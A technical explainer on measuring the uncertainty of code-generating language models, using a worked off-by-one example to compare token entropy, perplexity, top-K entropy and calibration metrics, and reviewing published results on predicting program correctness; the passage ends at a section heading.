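# Uncertainty signals in code models: how token-level and whole-program measures work, and where names, syntax and long-range dependencies mislead them

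## How a code model's uncertainty is measured

A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, such as a keyword, an operator or part of a name. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Uncertainty signals are numbers that researchers derive from these probabilities, or from repeated runs of the model, to judge whether the finished program is likely to be correct. A reliable signal would save reviewers a good deal of work. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that reviews high-confidence code lightly, reads medium-confidence code more carefully and rejects the rest.

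Raw probabilities do not support such a policy well. In one of the study's examples, GPT-3.5's completion of a line contains a known bug, yet its tokens have an average probability of 91%. Among the thousands of line completions in the study, those with an average above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

Researchers measure a code model's uncertainty in roughly three ways. Some use the token probabilities but look only at the few most uncertain tokens. Others sample several programs for the same request and compare what the programs do. A third group trains a separate estimator of error, often a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Most of the published experiments used models older and weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so it is worth checking which model each result comes from.

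### One token at a time

A model picks each token from a large vocabulary. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give 199,997 tokens for one OpenAI tokenizer. At each step, the network takes in the request and everything it has written so far and produces one raw score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The loop adds the token to the text, with no way to change it later, and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

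Sampling usually has a temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature in effect produces a different language model. Entropies from papers that use different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

A small example makes the quantities easier to follow. The function and all its numbers are fictitious. Someone asks for the average of the readings at or above a limit, and the model writes:

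```python
def mean_at_or_above(readings, limit):
    kept = [r for r in readings if r > limit]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

For the readings 10, 20 and 30 and a limit of 20, this function should return 25. It returns 30 because it uses `>` instead of `>=`, which drops the reading equal to the limit.

Suppose the program has 40 tokens. For the new list's name, the model gave `kept` a probability of 0.4 and `result` and `filtered` 0.3 each, and any of the three would have worked. For the comparison operator, it gave `>` (wrong) 0.9 and `>=` (right) 0.1. It was nearly certain about each of the other 38 tokens.

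Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one position. For a request $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already on the page, the entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Zero means that a single option holds all the probability. The variable name comes to 1.09 nats and the comparison to 0.33, and each of the remaining tokens has 0.01. So the harmless choice looks more than three times as uncertain as the harmful one, and a reader who went by entropy would check the name and pass over the bug.

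*EARL* (2025) found that in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, over 80% of generated tokens had an entropy below 0.15 and only a small minority exceeded 0.6. The uncertain tokens tended to be ones that govern control or timing, which is more encouraging than high uncertainty on a variable name. A bug can also be as small as one operator. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) shows a function by GPT-4o, meant to shift the digits of a number, in which only a `>=` needed repair.

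Outsiders often cannot compute the entropy exactly. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, note that OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. The two researchers assigned the remaining probability to a single artificial "other" token, and warn that the resulting entropy estimate is probably slightly too low.

Perplexity starts from the token that actually stands in the text. For a single token it is the inverse of that token's probability. For a passage of $T$ tokens it is the geometric mean of those inverses:

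$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}.$$

In the example, `>` has a perplexity of 1.11 and `>=` would have a perplexity of 10, while the entropy at that position is 0.33 nats whichever the model writes. Perplexity also works on code somebody else wrote, since the model only has to score the tokens. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way, both for single tokens and for whole snippets.

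Researchers applied these measures to code before today's models existed. In 2012 Hindle, Barr and colleagues argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* that the programs people write are repetitive enough for a statistical model to predict. They used n-gram models, which estimate a token's probability by counting what has followed the same few preceding tokens. They trained each model on 90% of a text and measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on the other 10%. Cross-entropy was a little under 8 bits per token for English and below 2 for some of the ten Java projects, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 256 and 4. Java's stricter grammar did not fully explain the difference, because a model trained on one project predicted that project better than the others, and each project has its own vocabulary and habits. Sequences longer than three or four tokens improved prediction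 little, so these models captured local patterns but nothing that depends on a definition further up the file.

### From tokens to a whole program

The chain rule of probability connects a token to a program. The probability of a complete program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of a program's token probabilities shrinks as the program gets longer, whatever the quality of the code. Four hundred tokens at 0.99 each multiply to about 0.02. Researchers therefore usually adjust for length, and they combine the token values into one number in several ways. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities and also the lowest probability. Spiess and colleagues use the arithmetic mean and the plain product. *When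 Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) averages the token entropies. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) takes the highest token entropy, or the average of the K highest.

All of these measures aggregate token scores. The table gives their values for the faulty function and for the same function with the correct operator. For the 38 low-entropy tokens, we assume a probability of 0.9987 each, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.01 nats when there is only one alternative token.

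| Score for one program | With `>` (wrong) | With `>=` (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean token entropy, in nats | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Highest token entropy, in nats | 1.09 | 1.09 |

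None of the scores in the table ranks the correct program above the wrong one. The probability scores favour the wrong program only because `>` was the more likely token. The entropy scores are equal because entropy is measured at a position and does not depend on which token the model then writes. The example was constructed to show this failure. The same scores can be useful where the more likely token is usually the correct one, and experiments have to determine how often that is the case.

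There is a different question one can ask, about all the programs the model might have written. The entropy over complete programs is

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[H_t\right].$$

The first sum runs over every possible program. The second form applies the chain rule for entropy. It averages the token entropy at each position over all the beginnings the model might have produced up to that point, then adds these averages together.

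Herbold and Lemmerich represent a model's possible outputs as a tree, in which each node is a partial text and each branch is a next token. Adding up the token entropies of one finished program follows a single path through this tree, so the sum accounts for the options rejected at each step but not for what would have come after them. In their example, a model starts with "foo" or "bar", each with probability 0.49, so about half of the outputs take each branch. The entropy along a "foo" path leaves out everything that could follow "bar".

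In the averaging function, leaving aside the 38 quiet tokens, the path through `kept` has an entropy of 1.09 nats at the name plus 0.33 at the comparison, which comes to 1.41 when added before rounding. If the odds at the comparison are the same after every name, the whole tree has the same entropy. But if the model were split evenly between `>` and `>=` after `result`, which has a probability of 0.3, the entropy of the comparison there would be 0.69 nats. The path through `kept` would still have 1.41 nats, while the tree would have 1.09 + 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.69, or about 1.52.

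The term "sequence-level uncertainty" is used for two different quantities. *Code Is More Than Text* uses it for a score built from the token entropies of one program. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use it for uncertainty over all the sequences a model could produce, and their experiments were on translation and speech recognition. "Aggregated token score" and "whole-program uncertainty" are less ambiguous names. A claim that sequence-level uncertainty predicts bugs could refer to either quantity, and whole-program uncertainty usually takes several programs to measure, while an aggregated token score needs only one.

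With the vocabulary above, there are about 10²¹² strings of 40 tokens, too many to sum over the whole tree. Malinin and Gales instead estimate the entropy from samples, in two ways. One averages the negative log-probability of the sampled sequences. The other averages the token entropies along each sequence, and tends to be steadier when there are few samples. Both divide by length. The second method also connects the two meanings, because if the model draws a program at random, the sum of its token entropies is a one-sample estimate of the entropy of the whole tree. Many of the code experiments score greedily decoded programs, which do not give such an estimate because greedy decoding takes the same path every time.

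An exact whole-program entropy would still treat programs with different text as different outcomes, even when they do the same thing. In the example, 1.09 of the 1.41 nats come from the choice of a variable name. Grouping the six possible programs by behaviour leaves two groups, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. Functional entropy applies this grouping to sampled programs and measures the entropy over the groups.

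### What counts as correct

To test any of these measures, researchers need to know which programs are correct. They usually check this by running tests hidden from the model. *Code Is More Than Text* counts a program as correct only if it passes every hidden test in a problem's official suite. Bouchard and colleagues do the same for Python and Java, but for database queries they compare the output with that of a reference query.

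The older alternative to testing is to check whether the program exactly matches a known solution. Spiess and colleagues think this is too strict. For the averaging function, a program that named its list `filtered` would not match a reference that used `kept`, even though both would pass the tests.

However, tests can be wrong or too few, and some are flaky, so the same code passes on one run and fails on the next. If a suite tested the faulty function only on the readings 10, 25 and 30 with a limit of 20, the function would return 27.5, the right answer, and the suite would mark the program correct. A signal that had rightly given this program low confidence would then score worse, so a signal's measured accuracy depends partly on the tests.

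### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can rank programs well, be well calibrated, or both. Good ranking means that correct programs tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Good calibration means that, for example, about 70% of programs with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. A team that can review only ten programs out of a hundred just needs good ranking, but one that wants to accept code at a stated risk also needs calibration.

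In a hypothetical set of ten programs, five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those pass their tests. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two of those pass. The base rate, the share of all ten that pass, is 0.6.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct programs above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The six correct and four wrong programs make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The correct program has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong program has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

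Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the programs into $m$ buckets by confidence, compares each bucket's average confidence with the share that was correct, and averages the gaps by bucket size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n} \left| \mathrm{correct}_i - \mathrm{confidence}_i \right|.$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the buckets are equally large, which gives 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. For the ten programs it is 0.225, and lower is better. On its own the figure is hard to interpret, because easy and hard problem sets have different base rates. GPT-4o solved 85% of one set of short problems in Gros and Devanbu's data, and 24% of a set from real GitHub projects. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the result with a lazy forecaster who gives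 every program the base rate $r$:

$$\mathrm{BSS} = \frac{B_{\mathrm{ref}} - B}{B_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad B_{\mathrm{ref}} = r(1 - r).$$

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the skill score is (0.24 − 0.225) / 0.24, or about 0.06. This is small, but Spiess and colleagues point out that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

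The measures can disagree sharply, as a few changes to the same ten programs show:

| Confidence for the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −1.12 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 for every program | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every confidence by ten ruins the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. The third row shows what a good rescaling can achieve. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a two-parameter curve from raw confidence to the observed success rate. It requires a set of programs already known to be correct or incorrect. In the last row, a forecaster gives every program the same confidence and gets a perfect ECE score, so ECE shouldn't be trusted by itself.

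Gros and Devanbu used the lowest token probability in each line of GPT-4o's code as the confidence that the line would need no repair. The skill score was −0.34 and the ECE was 0.29. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 but raised the skill score only to 0.03, because it moved nearly all the confidences to around the base rate. The AUROC was 0.61, so there was little signal to rescale.

Entropy is not a probability and can exceed one, so it must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured. Many papers report only how well it ranks outputs. Rakasi and colleagues report that mean token entropy correlates with passing the tests at −0.42 for Llama-3.2-3B and about −0.2 for two other small models. The correlation is negative, as expected, but weak.

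### Open choices and missing knowledge

The link is weak partly because entropy does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. At the variable name, the model spread its probability over options that were all acceptable. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself. At the comparison, the model put most of its probability on a mistake and a little on the right answer. This is called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the same point for question answering, where a model may have the answer and still produce several valid responses because several phrasings are equally correct. Sampling more outputs does not by itself separate the two kinds. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), variation between samples reflects both.

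Malinin and Gales separate uncertainty in the data from missing knowledge by using an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. They average the models' predictions and take the entropy of that average as the total uncertainty. They then subtract the average of the models' own entropies, which measures the uncertainty in the data. The remainder measures disagreement between the models, which they interpret as missing knowledge. Suppose one model gives `>` a probability of 0.9 and `>=` a probability of 0.1, and a second model gives the reverse. The averaged prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, each model's own entropy is 0.33, and the disagreement is 0.37. If both models instead give three possible names probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is 1.09 nats and the disagreement is zero. The method fails if all the models make the same mistake, and it requires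 several models, but most users of a code model have only one.

A third source of uncertainty is the request itself. If the request had said "readings over the limit", some people would have meant to include readings equal to the limit and some would not. Gros and Devanbu avoid the word "buggy" partly for this reason and ask whether code matches the user's intent. The uncertainty may come from an ambiguous prompt and have nothing to do with the model's ability.

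Entropy can also be low when a task has several valid answers. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" with a probability of almost exactly one. When asked to roll a die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.96, with an entropy of 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die. Every answer was valid. The same could happen in code when a programming style has made one variable name habitual, even though other names would work.

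Three features of source code make these situations especially hard to tell apart. Programmers can choose a name, or identifier, freely when they introduce it, but every later use must match it exactly. Syntax forces many tokens regardless of what the program does, but it also permits short, valid patterns such as `3 + V1++`, known as atoms of confusion, that mislead human readers. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that these patterns also raise the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In a long-range dependency, the right token depends on distant code, as when the comment containing "at or above" is several hundred lines before the comparison.

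## The case for looking at the most uncertain tokens

A reader can usually work out what a wrong word in a sentence should have been from the words around it, but a flipped operator, an off-by-one index or a misspelled function name can make a whole program crash or return the wrong answer. *Code Is More Than Text* calls this "token fragility". If correctness depends on a few positions, the argument goes, the signs of an error should be at those positions too, and averaging over the whole program hides them among hundreds of tokens that the model could hardly have got wrong. Looking only at the tokens where the model was least sure should therefore work better.

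The approach also takes little extra compute, because it doesn't need further samples, tests or a second model. It might even give reviewers a list of places to check. Ranking programs well would not be enough for that, because uncertain tokens could show that a program is probably wrong without showing where the error is.

### Five scores for one program

The scores for a program of $T$ tokens differ in how many of the tokens they use. Mean entropy and length-normalized probability, which is the inverse of perplexity, draw on all of them. Maximum entropy and minimum token probability each keep a single extreme token. Top-K entropy lies between the two approaches. It sorts the token entropies from highest to lowest, $H_{(1)} \geq H_{(2)} \geq \dots$, and averages the first $K$:

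$$U_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_{(i)}.$$

With $K = 1$ this is the maximum entropy, and with $K = T$ it is the mean.

Bouchard and colleagues convert each token's entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1. They compute the entropy over a fixed number of the most probable tokens, divide it by its maximum possible value, and subtract the result from one. The lowest confidence in a program, called its minimum token negentropy, was usually the best score they found using a single program.

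### What averaging hides

In the averaging function from the previous section, the model gave the wrong operator `>` a probability of 0.9. Suppose instead that the model had been split evenly between `>` and `>=`, and still wrote `>`. The entropy of the comparison would rise from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, the most that two options allow. The scores for the whole program would change as follows:

| Score for the faulty program | Comparison at 0.9 and 0.1 | Comparison at 0.5 and 0.5 |
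|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, in nats | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Maximum entropy, in nats | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top-5 entropy, in nats | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The small change in the mean is not a problem in itself, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In relative terms, the two measures rise by similar amounts, 20% for the mean and 25% for top-5 entropy. The problem is the mean's sensitivity to the other 38 tokens. If each of them had an entropy of 0.02 nats instead of 0.01, the mean would rise by 0.0095, slightly more than it does when the decisive token becomes a coin flip. The same background change would add only 0.006 to top-5 entropy, compared with 0.074 for the coin flip. In a program of 400 tokens with the same two uncertain positions, the coin flip would raise the mean by less than 0.001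 and top-5 entropy by as much as before.

Maximum entropy has a different weakness. It stays at 1.09, and the minimum probability stays at 0.40, because both values come from the harmless variable name. Top-5 entropy reflects the coin flip because it includes both tokens, though 60% of its value still comes from the name.

### Results on Python programs

*Code Is More Than Text* (June 2026) tests top-K entropy, with K set to 5, on five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding. The problems came from four Python sets. Two were from APPS, a collection of competitive-programming tasks, and contained 1,000 introductory and 1,000 interview-level problems. The other two were 164 short functions from HumanEval and 500 from MBPP. The researchers measured how well the score ranked passing programs above failing ones. For comparison,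 they sampled ten programs per problem and measured the agreement between them in three ways.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the four problem sets. The sampling column shows the best of the three methods for each model, and the last column is a combined score.

| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Top-5 entropy | Best sampling method | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
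| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.689 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.791 |

Top-5 entropy beat mean entropy in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, by about 0.09 on average. This is good evidence that averaging hides some of the signal. On Qwen3-14B, top-5 entropy also matched the best sampling method while taking 2.29 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.10.

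Top-5 entropy did less well on the other models. It did about as well as sampling on Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral-Small, but scored 0.10 lower than sampling on Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Qwen3-32B is a larger version of Qwen3-14B, so results can differ greatly even between closely related models.

The choice of problems matters as much. Qwen3-14B reached 0.813 on introductory APPS problems but only 0.570 on MBPP, where no model exceeded 0.62. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite scored 0.466 on HumanEval, slightly worse than guessing. HumanEval is too small for fine comparisons, though, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed only 31 of its problems and Qwen3-Coder-30B only nine.

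The single most uncertain token was often not enough. Maximum entropy did slightly worse than the mean on both general-purpose Qwen3 models. Averaged over all models and problem sets, AUROC rose as K went from 1 to 5 and then levelled off. This fits the running example, where a harmless name is the only token counted when K is 1. AUROC must eventually fall, since the score is just the mean when K equals the program's length.

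Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, found dilution in question answering too. For Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.39, compared with 0.75 for minimum token probability. They note that the minimum also reacts to rare but correct words and to words that the tokenizer splits oddly. Using the lowest average probability over any pair of neighbouring words raised AUROC to 0.84, although on another question set, Natural Questions, the plain minimum did slightly better. The advantage of extreme scores may come more from most tokens in any text being easy to predict than from code being fragile.

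### Comments, other languages and the combined score

The prompt in *Code Is More Than Text* asked for brief comments, so uncertainty could be measured separately for code and comments. On Qwen3-14B, top-5 entropy had an AUROC of 0.716 when computed from code tokens alone and 0.375 from comment tokens alone. A value that far below 0.5 means that programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. One possible reason is that there are many good ways to word an explanation, but the experiment does not test this. Including the comments still helped slightly, with an AUROC of 0.728 for all tokens together. The gain is small enough that it would be worth repeating the test on another model before relying on it.

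The researchers also had Qwen3-Coder-30B solve translated HumanEval problems in four other languages:

| AUROC | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Top-5 entropy | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Better of two sampling methods | 0.581 | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.597 |

Dropping the easy tokens helped in every language. Whether the score then used one token or five made almost no difference.

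The combined score adds two signals to top-5 entropy. The first is the share of ten tests written by the model that the program passes. The second is how well ten plain-language plans written by the model agree with each other. The researchers converted all three signals to ranks and gave top-5 entropy a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. The combined score averaged 0.776 over the five models, compared with 0.696 for the best sampling method on each.

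Entropy contributes little to that gain. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, removing it lowered AUROC by 0.002, while removing the plans lowered it by 0.009 and removing the tests by 0.131. MBPP is a poor benchmark for judging entropy, however, because top-5 entropy was weak there for every model. On introductory APPS problems, top-5 entropy alone beat the combined score for both Qwen3-14B (0.813 against 0.792) and Qwen3-Coder-30B (0.807 against 0.796). Entropy seems to be useful for some problem sets and nearly useless for others, and nobody can yet predict which sets it will help with.

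### Where the uncertain tokens are

Even with a good ranking, the uncertain tokens may not be the ones that went wrong. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the exact token at which a program goes wrong. It compared the syntax trees of failed HumanEval programs by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with those of correct solutions, after removing names and comments. An annotator then confirmed each divergence and marked its first token, ignoring equally valid alternatives. In one case the model had written `>` where the solution had `>=`, the same mistake as in the averaging function.

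The 46 errors found in these programs had a median entropy of 1.26, compared with 0.03 for the other 2,889 steps. This is probably the most direct support for looking at the most uncertain tokens. But the two groups overlap. A quarter of the errors had an entropy below 0.63, and a quarter of the other steps had one above 0.34. A reviewer who checked every step above 0.34 would find at least three quarters of the errors, but would also check about 720 steps without errors, or roughly 16 per program.

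The procedure also favours the kinds of error where the model tends to be uncertain. Forty of the 46 errors were at the start of a line, where the model chooses between, say, a loop and a `return`. Wrong names and wrong library calls could not appear because the comparison removed names. Since all the programs had failed, the procedure did not measure how many equally uncertain choices turned out well in correct programs.

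He et al. then built a decoder that pauses at uncertain tokens. To further support this approach, they fed correct solutions to nine models and found that entropy correlated at 0.46 to 0.52 with how far down the model ranked the solution's next token. But a low rank doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake. The solution's token would also rank lower if the model merely preferred the name `kept` to the solution's `filtered`.

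*EARL* (November 2025) found a similar pattern in Verilog. The researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek coder model with 7 billion parameters and recorded the entropy of more than 210,000 tokens it generated. Among frequent tokens, they compared the 100 with the highest average entropy to the 100 with the lowest. Module headers, port lists and white space had low entropy. The high-entropy tokens included conditions, operations on data and the triggers that determine when a circuit responds to a signal. In one counter design, `if` and `begin` were uncertain, while `end`, `endmodule` and numbers had almost no entropy. The same word could be in either group depending on its position.

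These are plausible places for a design to go wrong, but the analysis does not check whether errors occurred there. The low entropy on numbers is also a reason for some caution, since a wrong bit width can ruin a circuit.

The training experiment in *EARL* is a less direct test. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for working code, and updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response. On 143 machine-written problems, the resulting model solved 72.9% at the first attempt, against 72.7% when training used all tokens, which suggests that the other tokens added little. But training on the top 40% gave only 67.8%. On a set of 29 larger designs, training on the top 80% did best, with 21 solved within five attempts, compared with 20 for the top 20% and 18 for all tokens. These results show no clear pattern, and differences of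 one to three designs mean little.

### Uncertain tokens that do not matter

*EARL* took the idea that uncertain tokens are turning points from research on mathematical reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) coined the term "forking tokens" for high-entropy tokens, on the grounds that they often lead to different lines of reasoning. Its entropy threshold was 0.672 nats, and about a fifth of the tokens exceeded it.

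Uncertainty about a token does not always reflect a choice between lines of reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning tokens, which set the strategy of a solution, from the rest. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation, so high entropy alone was not enough to identify the important tokens.

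Researchers can avoid the problem by defining important tokens by their effect on the outcome. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. The search estimates that chance by having the model finish the text many times from the same point and counting the successes. Pivotal tokens were often choices that led to a harder route rather than mistakes, so a token that lowers the chance of success may not be the one that needs repair.

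### Confident mistakes

Conversely, a decisive token can have low entropy. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that the distribution of final answers changes at that token. Many of the tokens where a change was most likely had high probabilities.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, studied the question in mathematics with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had the model complete each partial solution 64 times and called a token a "cliff" if adding it lowered the success rate by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. Cliffs seem to matter. When Llama-3.1-8B resumed failed solutions to school-level problems just before the first cliff, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% just after it. But between 9% and 48% of cliffs, depending on the model, were tokens to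 which the model had given a probability above 99%.

That last figure should be treated with suspicion. Let $s$ be the chance of success before a token, $p$ the token's probability, $s_w$ the chance after it and $s_o$ the average chance after the alternatives. Then $s = p\,s_w + (1-p)\,s_o$, and therefore

$$s - s_w = (1-p)(s_o - s_w) \leq 1 - p.$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 can lower the true chance of success by at most 0.01, far less than a cliff requires, so the near-certain cliffs are probably noise. When the true success rate is one half, chance would produce a false cliff roughly once in every few hundred tokens, and Ko and colleagues tested every token. They also report that near-certain cliffs are more common in larger models and suggest that errors become more deterministic with scale, but that conclusion depends on the same doubtful cases. The 0.01 limit applies to any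 outcome, so the high-probability turning points in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* warrant similar caution.

The inequality doesn't justify the view, though, because it concerns a change in the odds, and a bug can occur with little or no change in them. In the averaging function, the chance of a correct program is 0.1 before the comparison and zero after `>`. If the model had given `>` a probability of 0.99, the chance would already have been 0.01, and writing the same bug would have lowered it by only 0.01. Gros and Devanbu label tokens as a reviewer would want, by finding a minimal repair and marking what it changes. By that standard, a decisive token can have any entropy.

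Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give a related limit in terms of information. For a fixed request, the information that a stretch of code $W$ carries about whether the finished program is correct is at most the expected sum of its token entropies:

$$I(\text{correct};\, W) \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in W} H_t\Big].$$

In the running example, the comparison operator alone determines whether the function works, so all 0.33 nats of its entropy are information about correctness. The variable name has a higher entropy, 1.09 nats, but carries no information about correctness. Entropy therefore sets only an upper limit on how much a token reveals, so a token with low entropy reveals little, but one with high entropy doesn't necessarily reveal more.

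Their experiments concern security flaws in programs that pass their ordinary tests. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote code that checked a user's input against a list of forbidden words and then ran it with `eval`, a well-known risk. The model's uncertainty peaked on the list. Across 4,091 insecure programs, the most uncertain statement was the vulnerable one in only 5% of cases, while a random order would have put it first in 9%. Over all statements, uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.58, slightly better than chance. A second model, comparing how it would copy the code in a security review and in a style review, put the vulnerable statement first in 58% of programs. These results may not extend to ordinary logic errors, because Rahman and colleagues located the flaws with the help of static analyzers, tools that match known bad patterns. Those patterns are common in existing code, so models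 may write them with unusual confidence.

### Difficult problems or faulty code

The limit on information applies to programs written for the same request. Between requests, entropy can also be informative because a model's predictions may be less certain throughout a program when the problem is hard. *Code Is More Than Text* scores one program per problem, so every pair in its AUROC compares solutions to two different problems. A score that measured only difficulty could therefore do well without responding to bugs. Length may add to this effect, since harder problems often need longer programs, which have more chances to include a few very uncertain tokens. Testing whether a score responds to bugs or only to difficulty would require ranking several programs for the same problem.

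Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also compare programs across problems, but with different models and harder tests. For programs from four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed the average probability of the least probable 10% of tokens in each program. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, CodeLlama's passing programs averaged 0.70 and its failing ones 0.65, and the other three models showed gaps of similar size. If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 to 0.68. On MBPP+, the range would be 0.53 to 0.61, close to the results for top-5 entropy on MBPP with larger models.

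A score based only on the least probable tokens separated passing from failing programs more clearly than an average over all tokens. This held for every model on HumanEval+, but for only one of the four on MBPP+. Even after Platt scaling, the score was barely better than a constant forecast. On MBPP+, its Brier skill score was 0.004 for both CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many library functions, two models gave their least probable tokens higher probabilities in failing programs than in passing ones, reversing the usual order. These tokens had an average probability of 0.73 in CodeLlama's failing programs and 0.60 in its passing ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 0.57 and 0.46. Both models passed fewer than one task in ten. Their failing programs also varied about twice as much in this score as their passing ones, so a group of failures with very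 high scores may account for the reversal. The average over all tokens also reversed, but by much less. Discarding the easy tokens removes noise, but it also enlarges the ranking error if a model assigns its highest probabilities to wrong programs.

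## The case for comparing what whole programs do

Renaming a variable changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Token scores, including the top-K entropy of *Code Is More Than Text*, still count uncertainty about names. The alternative is to sample several complete programs and count only differences in their behaviour.

Comparing behavior suits code better than prose, because anyone can run two programs on the same input and compare the results. Agreement also suggests correctness, since all correct solutions to a precisely stated task behave alike, while incorrect ones can go wrong in many different ways. If ten independently sampled programs do the same thing, the simplest explanation is that they are all correct.

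The idea of comparing what whole programs do is older than most uncertainty research on code. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) describes how AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, ran its candidate programs on the same inputs, grouped those with identical outputs and chose its answer from the largest group.

### From samples to an entropy

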